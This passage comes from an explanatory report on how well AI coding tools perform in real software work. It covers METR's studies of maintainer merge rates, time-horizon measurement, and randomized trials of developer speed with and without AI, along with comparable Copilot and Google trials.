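Vague instructions do not explain these failures. One task called for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The instructions gave the function's name and arguments and pointed to related code in the library, so they were nearly as precise as a contest problem statement. Unlike the maintainer's version, the model's version checked that each input was of the right type. Most of the tests compare the returned text with the expected text, so they do not help decide which version suits the library better.

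METR's researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a test-passing pull request mergeable, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15 pull requests. Both figures are well below the 1.3 hours the maintainers originally needed, but they may overstate how much time the model's drafts would save. METR calls the estimates very rough, and its researchers made them with the maintainer's finished solution in front of them. A developer working on an unsolved problem would have no such solution to compare the draft with.

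The study was small, and METR's own staff judged the code. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote for 95 problems. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

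On average, the five models passed the tests on a little over half of the problems. Maintainers would have merged the model's change on only about a fifth, or roughly a third after the adjustment. METR estimates the adjusted gap at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Many of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem despite passing the tests. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from better code quality, which suggests that models can learn these standards too.

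METR made the comparison easier for the models by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but harder by giving each model a single attempt. Human contributors normally revise their work after a reviewer's comments, and an AI asked for clearer names and a shorter function may deliver both within a minute. METR stresses that better instructions might fix many of the faults and that its results do not establish a fundamental limit on the models' abilities.

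Whether the gap will last depends partly on training. Verifiable rewards helped models become good at contests, but no simple program can check whether documentation is clear. METR suggests that AI judges might provide a useful training signal for such qualities. If they can, models may catch up on readability and documentation as they did on passing tests. In the 2026 study, maintainers' acceptance rates rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points, well within the margin of error.

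Projects could also relax their standards if AI systems did most of the maintenance. METR considers this possible but somewhat unlikely, because good tests and documentation become more useful as a project grows, whoever writes the code.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage score is a poor guide to how large a job an AI system can handle. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring this by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds half the time.

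METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and it averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task several times. If h is the model's time horizon and t is the time a person needs, METR's fitted curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. The curve has the same shape as the one behind contest ratings, with the length of the task taking the place of the opponent's rating. Unlike a rating, though, a time horizon has a unit that people outside the field understand.

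A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; AI agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

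The people who set the times were also new to the code. An experienced maintainer might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of a maintainer's work.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon in early 2025 was about 110 minutes and found that the record had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months. A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

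Like contest problems, METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly allow automatic scoring. METR calls real work "messier" because it involves other people, depends on earlier conversations and often has no exact measure of success. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's collection. Even these messier tasks were cleaner than most jobs, so a horizon measured on this collection probably overstates what a model can do at work.

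The August 2025 study helps separate the effect of a large codebase from the effect of a maintainer's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour on METR's self-contained tasks. With b at 1, the formula gives a 43% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% that METR measured on real tasks in large projects. Working in a big, unfamiliar codebase seems to have made little difference to whether the code passed its tests. The results were much worse only when METR's researchers judged the whole pull request, though 18 short tasks with unusually thorough tests are limited evidence.

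METR also calculated horizons from the maintainers' decisions in its 2026 study, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long each fix would take a person.

| Model | Horizon when tests decide | Horizon when maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
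| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These values are less reliable than METR's usual ones because SWE-bench problems vary little in length and the curve has to extend beyond the data. METR considers the large difference between the columns robust but draws no conclusion about which column's values are growing faster.

### Time horizons in late 2026

By 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

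*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

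In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam goes further, arguing that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. He attributes this to a selection effect, since a benchmark with automatic scoring has to leave out the messiest work. METR's findings on messy tasks support that explanation. Naam mainly criticizes the forecasts people have extrapolated from the chart, and METR's measurements do not depend on those forecasts.

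### How much of the gap appears before a developer is involved

GPT-5, a leading model of mid-2025, had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's self-contained tasks. On SWE-bench problems, its horizon was 39 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about two minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. The exact ratios mean little because the three figures are based on different tasks and different ways of estimating human time. In the more careful comparison, which uses the same problems and adjusts for fussy maintainers, nearly half of the apparent successes are still lost.

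Much of the gap between test scores and useful work was therefore already present in the AI's output in 2025, before any developer tried to use it. Neither of METR's merge studies covers a 2026 model, so the gap may have narrowed for ordinary bug fixes since then.

Even for the older models, these results cannot explain why developers became slower. A developer can discard a bad change and write the code by hand, as they would have without AI. Bad changes slow developers down only if developers spend more time requesting, checking and repairing the AI's work than it saves them, and measuring that requires a study of people at work.

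## The 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced developers believed AI had made them faster, even though it had slowed them down. METR (2025) considers this kind of trial a promising way to get early warning that AI is starting to automate AI research.

### How the trial worked

The researchers found participants through professional contacts and online forums, and by messaging active contributors to popular projects. On average, the codebases were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included the main compiler for the Haskell programming language and scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

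The developers chose their own tasks. Each listed real bugs, new features and other jobs, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. At least 40 of the 246 completed tasks came from machine-learning software, but these were also items from a project's to-do list rather than research experiments.

The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a coin flip decided whether they could use it. One task for the JavaScript library stdlib-js was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

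Developers could use AI on 136 of the completed tasks, with any tool they liked, or none if they thought it would not help. On the other 110, they could use search engines but not chatbots, coding agents or AI autocomplete. The usual tool was Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search a project, edit files and run commands. The usual models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

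Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked before each change was ready for review and how long they spent on corrections afterwards. Only active work counted, so if a reviewer took three days to reply and then asked for changes that took 20 minutes, the developer added 20 minutes. Counting corrections matters because careless AI code might save time at first but then need extra fixes during review that use up the time saved.

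Developers earned $150 an hour with or without AI. The researchers considered a bonus for each finished task but worried that developers would lower their standards or split tasks into smaller ones. Hourly pay gives people less reason to hurry, but it applied to both groups of tasks, so it could explain the result only if it slowed work with AI more than work without it.

### From working hours to a percentage

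The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. That figure is too high because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest.

Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

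log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The numbers α and δ describe how actual times relate to forecasts, and ε is the part of the time that the other terms don't explain. The effect of AI is β, which corresponds to a percentage change in time because the equation uses logarithms. This percentage is assumed to be the same for short and long tasks.

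A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 is 1.19. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.155 either side of that, which corresponds to slowdowns of 2% to 39%.

The forecasts are a fair measure of difficulty because the developers made them before they knew whether they would have AI. A developer who always underestimates will do so for both groups of tasks, so the habit does not bias the comparison.

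The researchers also checked whether the result depended on how they had measured time. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, so the researchers filled in an average time for corrections after review. They also tried extreme assumptions, adding an hour of corrections to the unreviewed tasks in one group and none to those in the other. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

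### What people expected and what they believed afterwards

The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
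| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20 minutes on such a task, but it had added 19 minutes. The outside experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were further off, although they had read a detailed description of the study and would be paid more for an accurate answer.

Developers gave their estimates afterwards in response to a single exit survey question, which asked how much AI had changed their speed over the whole study. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so fading memories may have added to the error. But the answers were close to their forecasts from before the study, which suggests that weeks of using the tools had done little to correct their expectations.

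The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could also roughly rank tasks by how much AI would help, though they overestimated the help throughout. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. On the other tasks, the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

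A developer who finishes a task in 119 minutes with AI could believe it saved time because they never see that the task would have taken 100 minutes without it. Newman (2025) concludes in *Not So Fast* that people who report a speedup from AI may be wrong. This applies to any survey that asks developers how much time they have saved.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to find out how AI had changed the work. Removing faulty recordings and a few other problem cases left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

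When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a 119-minute task, and waiting took about 4%, or about five minutes. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

These shares can't account for the whole slowdown. The researchers labelled shorter recordings first, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled set.

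Reviewing took so long partly because much of the output was unusable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and they often had to read, test or modify a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

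One participant maintained jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He used AI to write many similar tests. The nearby files had plenty of examples, but the AI kept missing simple conventions, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. He improved his instructions until he was getting three or four good tests in a row. Then the output would go bizarrely wrong, and he would have to start a new session and paste the instructions back in.

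The models also did badly at turning published web standards into code, which he had expected to be easy for them. In one case, a model kept adding a constant that the standard does not contain, because older parts of the standard had constants like it.

He still found the repetitive work more engaging with AI, treating it as a sort of game in which he tried to get the agent to do everything. Without AI, he just sat down and wrote code for a project he knew well. His experience suggests that developers misjudged their speed partly because time seems to pass faster when work is less tedious.

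### Which explanations the evidence supports

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so even the supported ones are tentative.

Over-optimism is one of the five factors. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so they would have kept using a tool that slowed them down only if they thought it was helping, and the survey shows that they thought so.

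Another factor is the developers' familiarity with their own code. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those for which they needed little documentation. It was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

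The third explanation is the AI's low reliability. The researchers also blame the size of the codebases and the unwritten knowledge about them. Developers described the AI making stray edits in large files and changes in the wrong place. One explained that his team knew to keep a particular line of code because of an odd case involving older versions, but the model had no access to that information. The evidence for these last two explanations comes mostly from the developers' accounts. They had misjudged the overall effect of AI, so they may have misjudged its causes too, though they were well placed to notice a specific bad edit.

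Several of the unsettled explanations concern how the developers used AI:

- **Waiting.** Some developers complained about slow responses, and one passed the time on Twitter. Another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.
- **Too little computation.** Cursor typically generated no more than a few thousand tokens at a time. Running many attempts and selecting the best might have worked better, but the trial did not test this.
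- **Overuse.** Some developers said that being in a study about AI had led them to use it when it wasn't productive. Those who reported using AI as they normally would lost somewhat less time, but the difference was too uncertain to settle the matter.
- **Ease.** Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have been willing to give up some speed for comfort.
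- **The choice of tasks.** The tasks were smaller than the developers' usual work and left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Clearly defined tasks should suit AI, but they also suit an expert working alone.

### Criticisms of the trial

The trial is open to criticism for having only 16 participants. They completed 246 tasks between them, but tasks done by the same developer may resemble each other, so each adds less information than a task from a different developer would. Becker and colleagues recalculated the confidence interval to allow for this and got a similar result. A stricter method, which repeatedly resampled developers and then their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval.

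A slightly wider interval could include zero, but it would still be far from the 24% to 39% savings that people had forecast.

Results for individual developers are far less certain. Three-quarters of them were slower with AI, but Quentin Anthony, one of the four who were faster, cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Anthony, an early adopter of AI coding tools, told DX, a developer productivity newsletter, that the researchers had been careful not to disturb his normal way of working. He contributed to GPT-NeoX, software for training language models, but his result is weak evidence that AI helps more with AI development. That project supplied only ten tasks, five with AI and five without, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

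Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The researchers trained them on a short call and sent tips during the study. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as those who didn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the slowdown. If the developers had only needed to learn the basics, the slowdown should have been smaller in both comparisons.

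The developers may have needed much more practice than they had. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which people could cite as evidence of a long learning curve. After the paper came out, a second developer told the researchers that he had filled in the survey incorrectly and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the comparison reduced the apparent speedup to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether more practice would have helped.

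Some developers also used a different editor when they couldn't use AI, so they might have been slower with AI because Cursor was unfamiliar. But those who used similar editors for both kinds of task still took 24% longer with AI.

The developers knew when they were using AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a coding assistant. They might have worked harder on the tasks without AI, perhaps to prove they could beat the machine. Newman argues that such enthusiasm should have faded over a study in which people completed about 15 tasks each, yet the slowdown persisted. That makes extra effort a less likely explanation, though the screen recording continued throughout and could have kept people working harder than usual.

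Developers could also do their tasks in any order. If they did the tasks without AI when they were fresh and left those with AI for the evening, AI would look worse than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers did not see everyone's whole working day and say they can't rule it out.

Some developers broke the rules or made little use of AI, but this can't explain the slowdown. The researchers found AI use in three of 54 labelled recordings where the rules forbade it. In about 16% of recordings where AI was allowed, developers didn't prompt a model. Both behaviours make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they would make any measured effect smaller.

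Unfinished tasks could have caused a more serious bias, because if developers had abandoned the hardest tasks when they couldn't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI would have been easier. But developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, often because the work turned out to be too hard. They said AI had nothing to do with these decisions, and the researchers found no sign that it had.

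**Quality.** There is no clear evidence that developers made up for some of the extra time they took with AI by producing better work. They wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the forecast length of the task, but the amount varied so much between tasks that the difference could be due to chance. According to Newman, the researchers read the changes and noticed slightly more tests and comments in the work done with AI, but nothing that clearly set it apart.

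AI may also have led developers to do more than the task required. Some said it had, but AI slowed them down less than it slowed the others, the opposite of what would be expected if extra work explained the slowdown. There is also little sign that AI made the work worse. Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. Time per task doesn't capture small differences in quality, so the true slowdown may have been somewhat less than 19%.

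The trial's developers and projects were unusual. Few programmers have spent five years on the same codebase, and few codebases have a million lines and strict reviewers. Becker and colleagues agree that this limits how widely the result applies, and they say the result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The developers who depended most on AI may also have stayed away, because taking part meant doing about half their tasks without it. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would probably not join a similar study for that reason. Another admitted to leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the selection effects that later undermined METR's follow-up were already present in early 2025, though probably much weaker.

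### What the authors do not claim

Becker and colleagues anticipated that people would read too much into the result. They do not claim that AI slows down most developers, that it fails to help in other professions, or that it slowed these developers down on every task.

The trial also leaves open whether the same models could have produced a speedup with better instructions, more computation, extra training on a particular project, or developers who had hundreds of hours of practice using them.

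The researchers were especially cautious about the future. Based on early results from METR's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone, they thought developers in the same setting might soon see a significant speedup if progress continued. By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in this trial.

### The models in the trial and the systems that won contests

The developers in the trial were not using the AI systems that were then doing best in contests, so the trial and the contest results together don't show that the same AI excelled at contests and failed at work.

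Developers could use AI in 44 of the tasks with labelled recordings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in 34% of these tasks, a version of it that reasons at length before answering appeared in 25%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in 23%. GPT-4o, which had done poorly in OpenAI's contest simulations, appeared in 11%, and the much stronger o1 appeared in one task (2%). o3, the highest-rated of these three OpenAI models, came out in April 2025, after the developers had finished most of their tasks.

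Even with access to o3, the developers would not have had the whole contest system, since OpenAI chose among more than 1,000 programs per problem, while a developer in Cursor usually got one suggestion at a time. The two results differ in the model, the amount of computation and the type of task, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

*METR Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks from two of the projects in the trial and judged the same code by two standards: whether it passed the tests and whether it was ready to merge. Only the standard changed, so the comparison is cleaner and gives better evidence that automatic scoring overstates how useful AI is at work. However, passing a project's tests is still very different from winning a programming contest.

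## Other controlled experiments with developers

The slowdown in the 2025 trial surprised people partly because earlier randomized trials had found that AI saved developers time. Those trials used older tools on different kinds of work.

### A small web server

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, an online job marketplace, in May and June 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. The other 50 worked without it. Both groups could search the web.

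The task was to write a toy web server in JavaScript. It only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, not handle real network traffic. The instructions gave the correct response for each case, such as the code 404 for a missing file. Participants could see the 12 tests, and the clock stopped when their program first passed all of them. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

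Developers who finished the task took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Slightly more people finished with Copilot, though that difference could be due to chance. If slow programmers were more likely to give up without Copilot, the true reduction was larger than measured.

Copilot users underestimated its effect, guessing afterwards that it had made them about 35% more productive, while developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reported speedups simply by lowering them all.

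This task was much like a contest problem, with a complete statement, almost no existing code and automatic scoring. The measured saving was the largest among the trials described here.

### Google's internal trial

For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues wanted a task closer to professional work. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 96 Google engineers and gave half of them AI. Each engineer started from a draft change of 474 lines in ten files and had to add a service that recorded a fictional product's messages in Google's internal storage. The engineers had to edit the tests and build files as well as the main code, all of it new to them. They were finished when every test passed.

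The AI group had three tools: autocomplete, a feature that adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edited code following written instructions. Developers in this group took an average of 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding time and previous use of AI, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with a confidence interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. The unadjusted difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the adjusted estimate just missed the usual threshold.

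### Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their normal jobs. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to some developers before others, choosing at random who got it first. The analysis covers 4,867 developers and counts the pull requests they completed each week.

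| Company | Developers at the start | Change in pull requests | Standard error | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 5,120 | +26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives a range of about 6% to 46% for the combined result. Cui and colleagues weighted each company's result by one divided by the square of its standard error, so the most precise result counted most. The manufacturer had the most developers but the least weight, because its trial lasted only a few weeks. Only Microsoft's result was statistically significant by itself.

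The 26% applies to developers who used Copilot, and many of those offered it did not. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's Copilot group signed up in the first two weeks. Suppose an offer raises a whole group's output by 4%, but only a fifth of the group accept it. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the users must have gained 20%. This correction is reasonable, but it also multiplies the random error by five. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the group offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests, which implied a gain of 22% for users, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. To get a more precise figure, the researchers gave more weight to periods when Copilot use differed most between the groups.

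Less experienced developers seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, recent hires produced 27% to 39% more, depending on whether the researchers counted pull requests, smaller saved changes or builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program). Longer-serving staff produced 8% to 13% more. The difference is consistent with several other studies, but it was not statistically significant here.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Microsoft's reviewers approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, while at Accenture the share of successful builds fell by about 17%. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. A rough analysis of that trial showed a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including the abandoned trial would reduce the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

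### Why these trials might disagree with the 2025 result

The table below puts the results on a common scale. The figure for the three companies assumes that AI did not change the size of pull requests or the hours people worked.

| Trial | Did the developers know the code? | What the researchers measured | Time with AI for a job that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server, 2022 | There was almost none to know | Time until 12 tests passed | 44 minutes |
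| Three companies, 2022–2023 | It varied | Pull requests per week | About 79 minutes |
| Google, 2024 | No | Time until all tests passed | 79 minutes |
| Open-source projects, 2025 | Yes, after five years on average | Time including corrections after review | 119 minutes |

Familiarity with the code probably best explains why the results differ. A developer who already knows where a bug is and how to fix it has little to gain from a suggestion, but still has to read it. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The larger gains for Microsoft's newer employees are also consistent with this explanation.

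At Google, by contrast, senior engineers may have gained slightly more from AI than junior ones, though the difference could easily be chance. But the senior engineers were working on code they had never seen. They had general skill, which helps in judging a suggestion, but lacked the detailed knowledge of the code that makes suggestions unnecessary. Studies that treat both as "experience" could easily reach conflicting conclusions. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 papers, found such conflicts. Junior developers generally seemed to benefit, while the results for senior developers included smaller gains, no effect and lower productivity. One paper found that only experienced developers benefited.

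What the timed trials measured also matters, but it probably explains less of the difference between their results. In the web server and Google trials, timing stopped when the tests passed, so the results exclude any repairs a reviewer might have demanded. In the 2025 trial, those repairs took only about six minutes longer with AI, too little to explain a slowdown of about 19 minutes on a 100-minute job.

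The outcome measure is a bigger problem for the company trials, because more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a non-randomized study of 718 firms, found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output.

Better tools can't explain the earlier gains, since the 2025 developers had much stronger models. How people used the tools may have mattered. Someone can dismiss an autocomplete suggestion at a glance, but a request to a chatbot or agent takes time to write, and the answer takes time to arrive and check. Pay could also have contributed. The freelancers earned more by finishing quickly and had no reason to polish code that passed the tests, while the open-source developers earned an hourly rate and had to satisfy reviewers on projects they cared about.

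The trials also differ in who ran them. Three of the four researchers behind the web server trial worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot, and Google tested its own tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls METR's 2025 trial the first independent randomized trial in its collection. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, but a company still chooses the task, and whether developers write a new web server or work on a ten-year-old compiler could decide the result.

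None of these trials varied one of these factors alone, so they can't show how much each one matters. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 different productivity-related measures in the 45 papers they reviewed and judged the studies too varied to combine into one average effect.

Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, cite an analysis of 29 studies that found a moderate average benefit from AI. An average like this doesn't help much in predicting how AI will affect a particular job, because it would combine groups such as Peng and colleagues' freelancers and the 2025 developers, whom AI affected in opposite ways.

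### METR's follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether its earlier result still held with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. The new developers' projects were more varied than those in the first trial, and some were smaller or newer. Many developers had started using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

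METR assigned tasks at random, as before. A negative number in the table means developers worked faster with AI.

| Group | Change in completion time | 95% confidence interval | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes (62 to 109) |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes (85 to 109) |

METR's update describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18% less time. The minus sign makes it easy to misread as a slowdown.

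Some people made a different mistake and treated an 18% productivity boost as a settled finding of the trial. METR objects to this claim in the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) because it considers its data too unreliable to support it. Both intervals also include zero.

The estimate went from +19% in the first trial to −18% for returning developers, but only ten of the original 16 took part again, and the two confidence intervals overlap. METR believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It calls the later trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

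### Why METR distrusted its own data

The most serious problem was the selection effect described earlier, in which developers did not take part or withheld tasks to avoid working without AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Microsoft had faced a similar problem in 2023, when it ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the comparison group wanted access.

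A study can completely miss a large benefit if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven.

- Without AI, the ten tasks take 100 hours.
- With AI, they take 3 × 1 + 7 × 10 = 73 hours, a saving of 27%.
- If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps, the study sees only the other seven. They take 70 hours either way, so the measured saving is zero.

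If participants all chose their tasks the same way, adding more of them would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

The size of the true effect also depends on how researchers average it. The equation from the 2025 trial averages proportional changes instead of adding up hours. For all ten tasks, it would give a time reduction of about 50%, because three tasks became ten times faster. Adding up the hours gives 27%, which is the figure a manager needs to estimate how many hours the team will save.

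METR doesn't know how many tasks its participants withheld. It thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose experience may best indicate what comes next.

Lower pay made the selection worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so a developer who expected to lose hours by working without AI was paid less to do so. METR believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the two changes happened at the same time and their effects can't be separated in this trial.

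Coding agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent runs for another 30. If the developer works on something else while the agent runs, the task takes either 10 minutes of attention or 40 minutes from start to finish. AI either cut the time by two-thirds or increased it by a third, depending on which number the developer reports.

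Even after submitting a task, developers were less likely to finish it if they could not use AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he or she had to do without AI. If the abandoned tasks are the hardest ones, this makes AI look less helpful than it is. The first trial did not have this problem.

Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, including how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The estimate would exaggerate the time saving if they worked less thoroughly with AI, and understate it if they wrote extra documentation with AI.

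### An independent reanalysis

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the forum writer TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for tasks and developers that gained more than average from AI. Across the whole sample, AI reduced completion time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain worked about 25% faster with AI.

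These differences support METR's concern about withheld tasks, because AI helped most with the tasks that developers expected it to help with most. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose a threshold that tended to produce a large difference, so the gap between 12% and 5% may be partly a result of that choice. The 25% figure is also likely to be partly due to luck, since it is the largest of 57 estimates. TFD did not calculate how uncertain any of these figures were.

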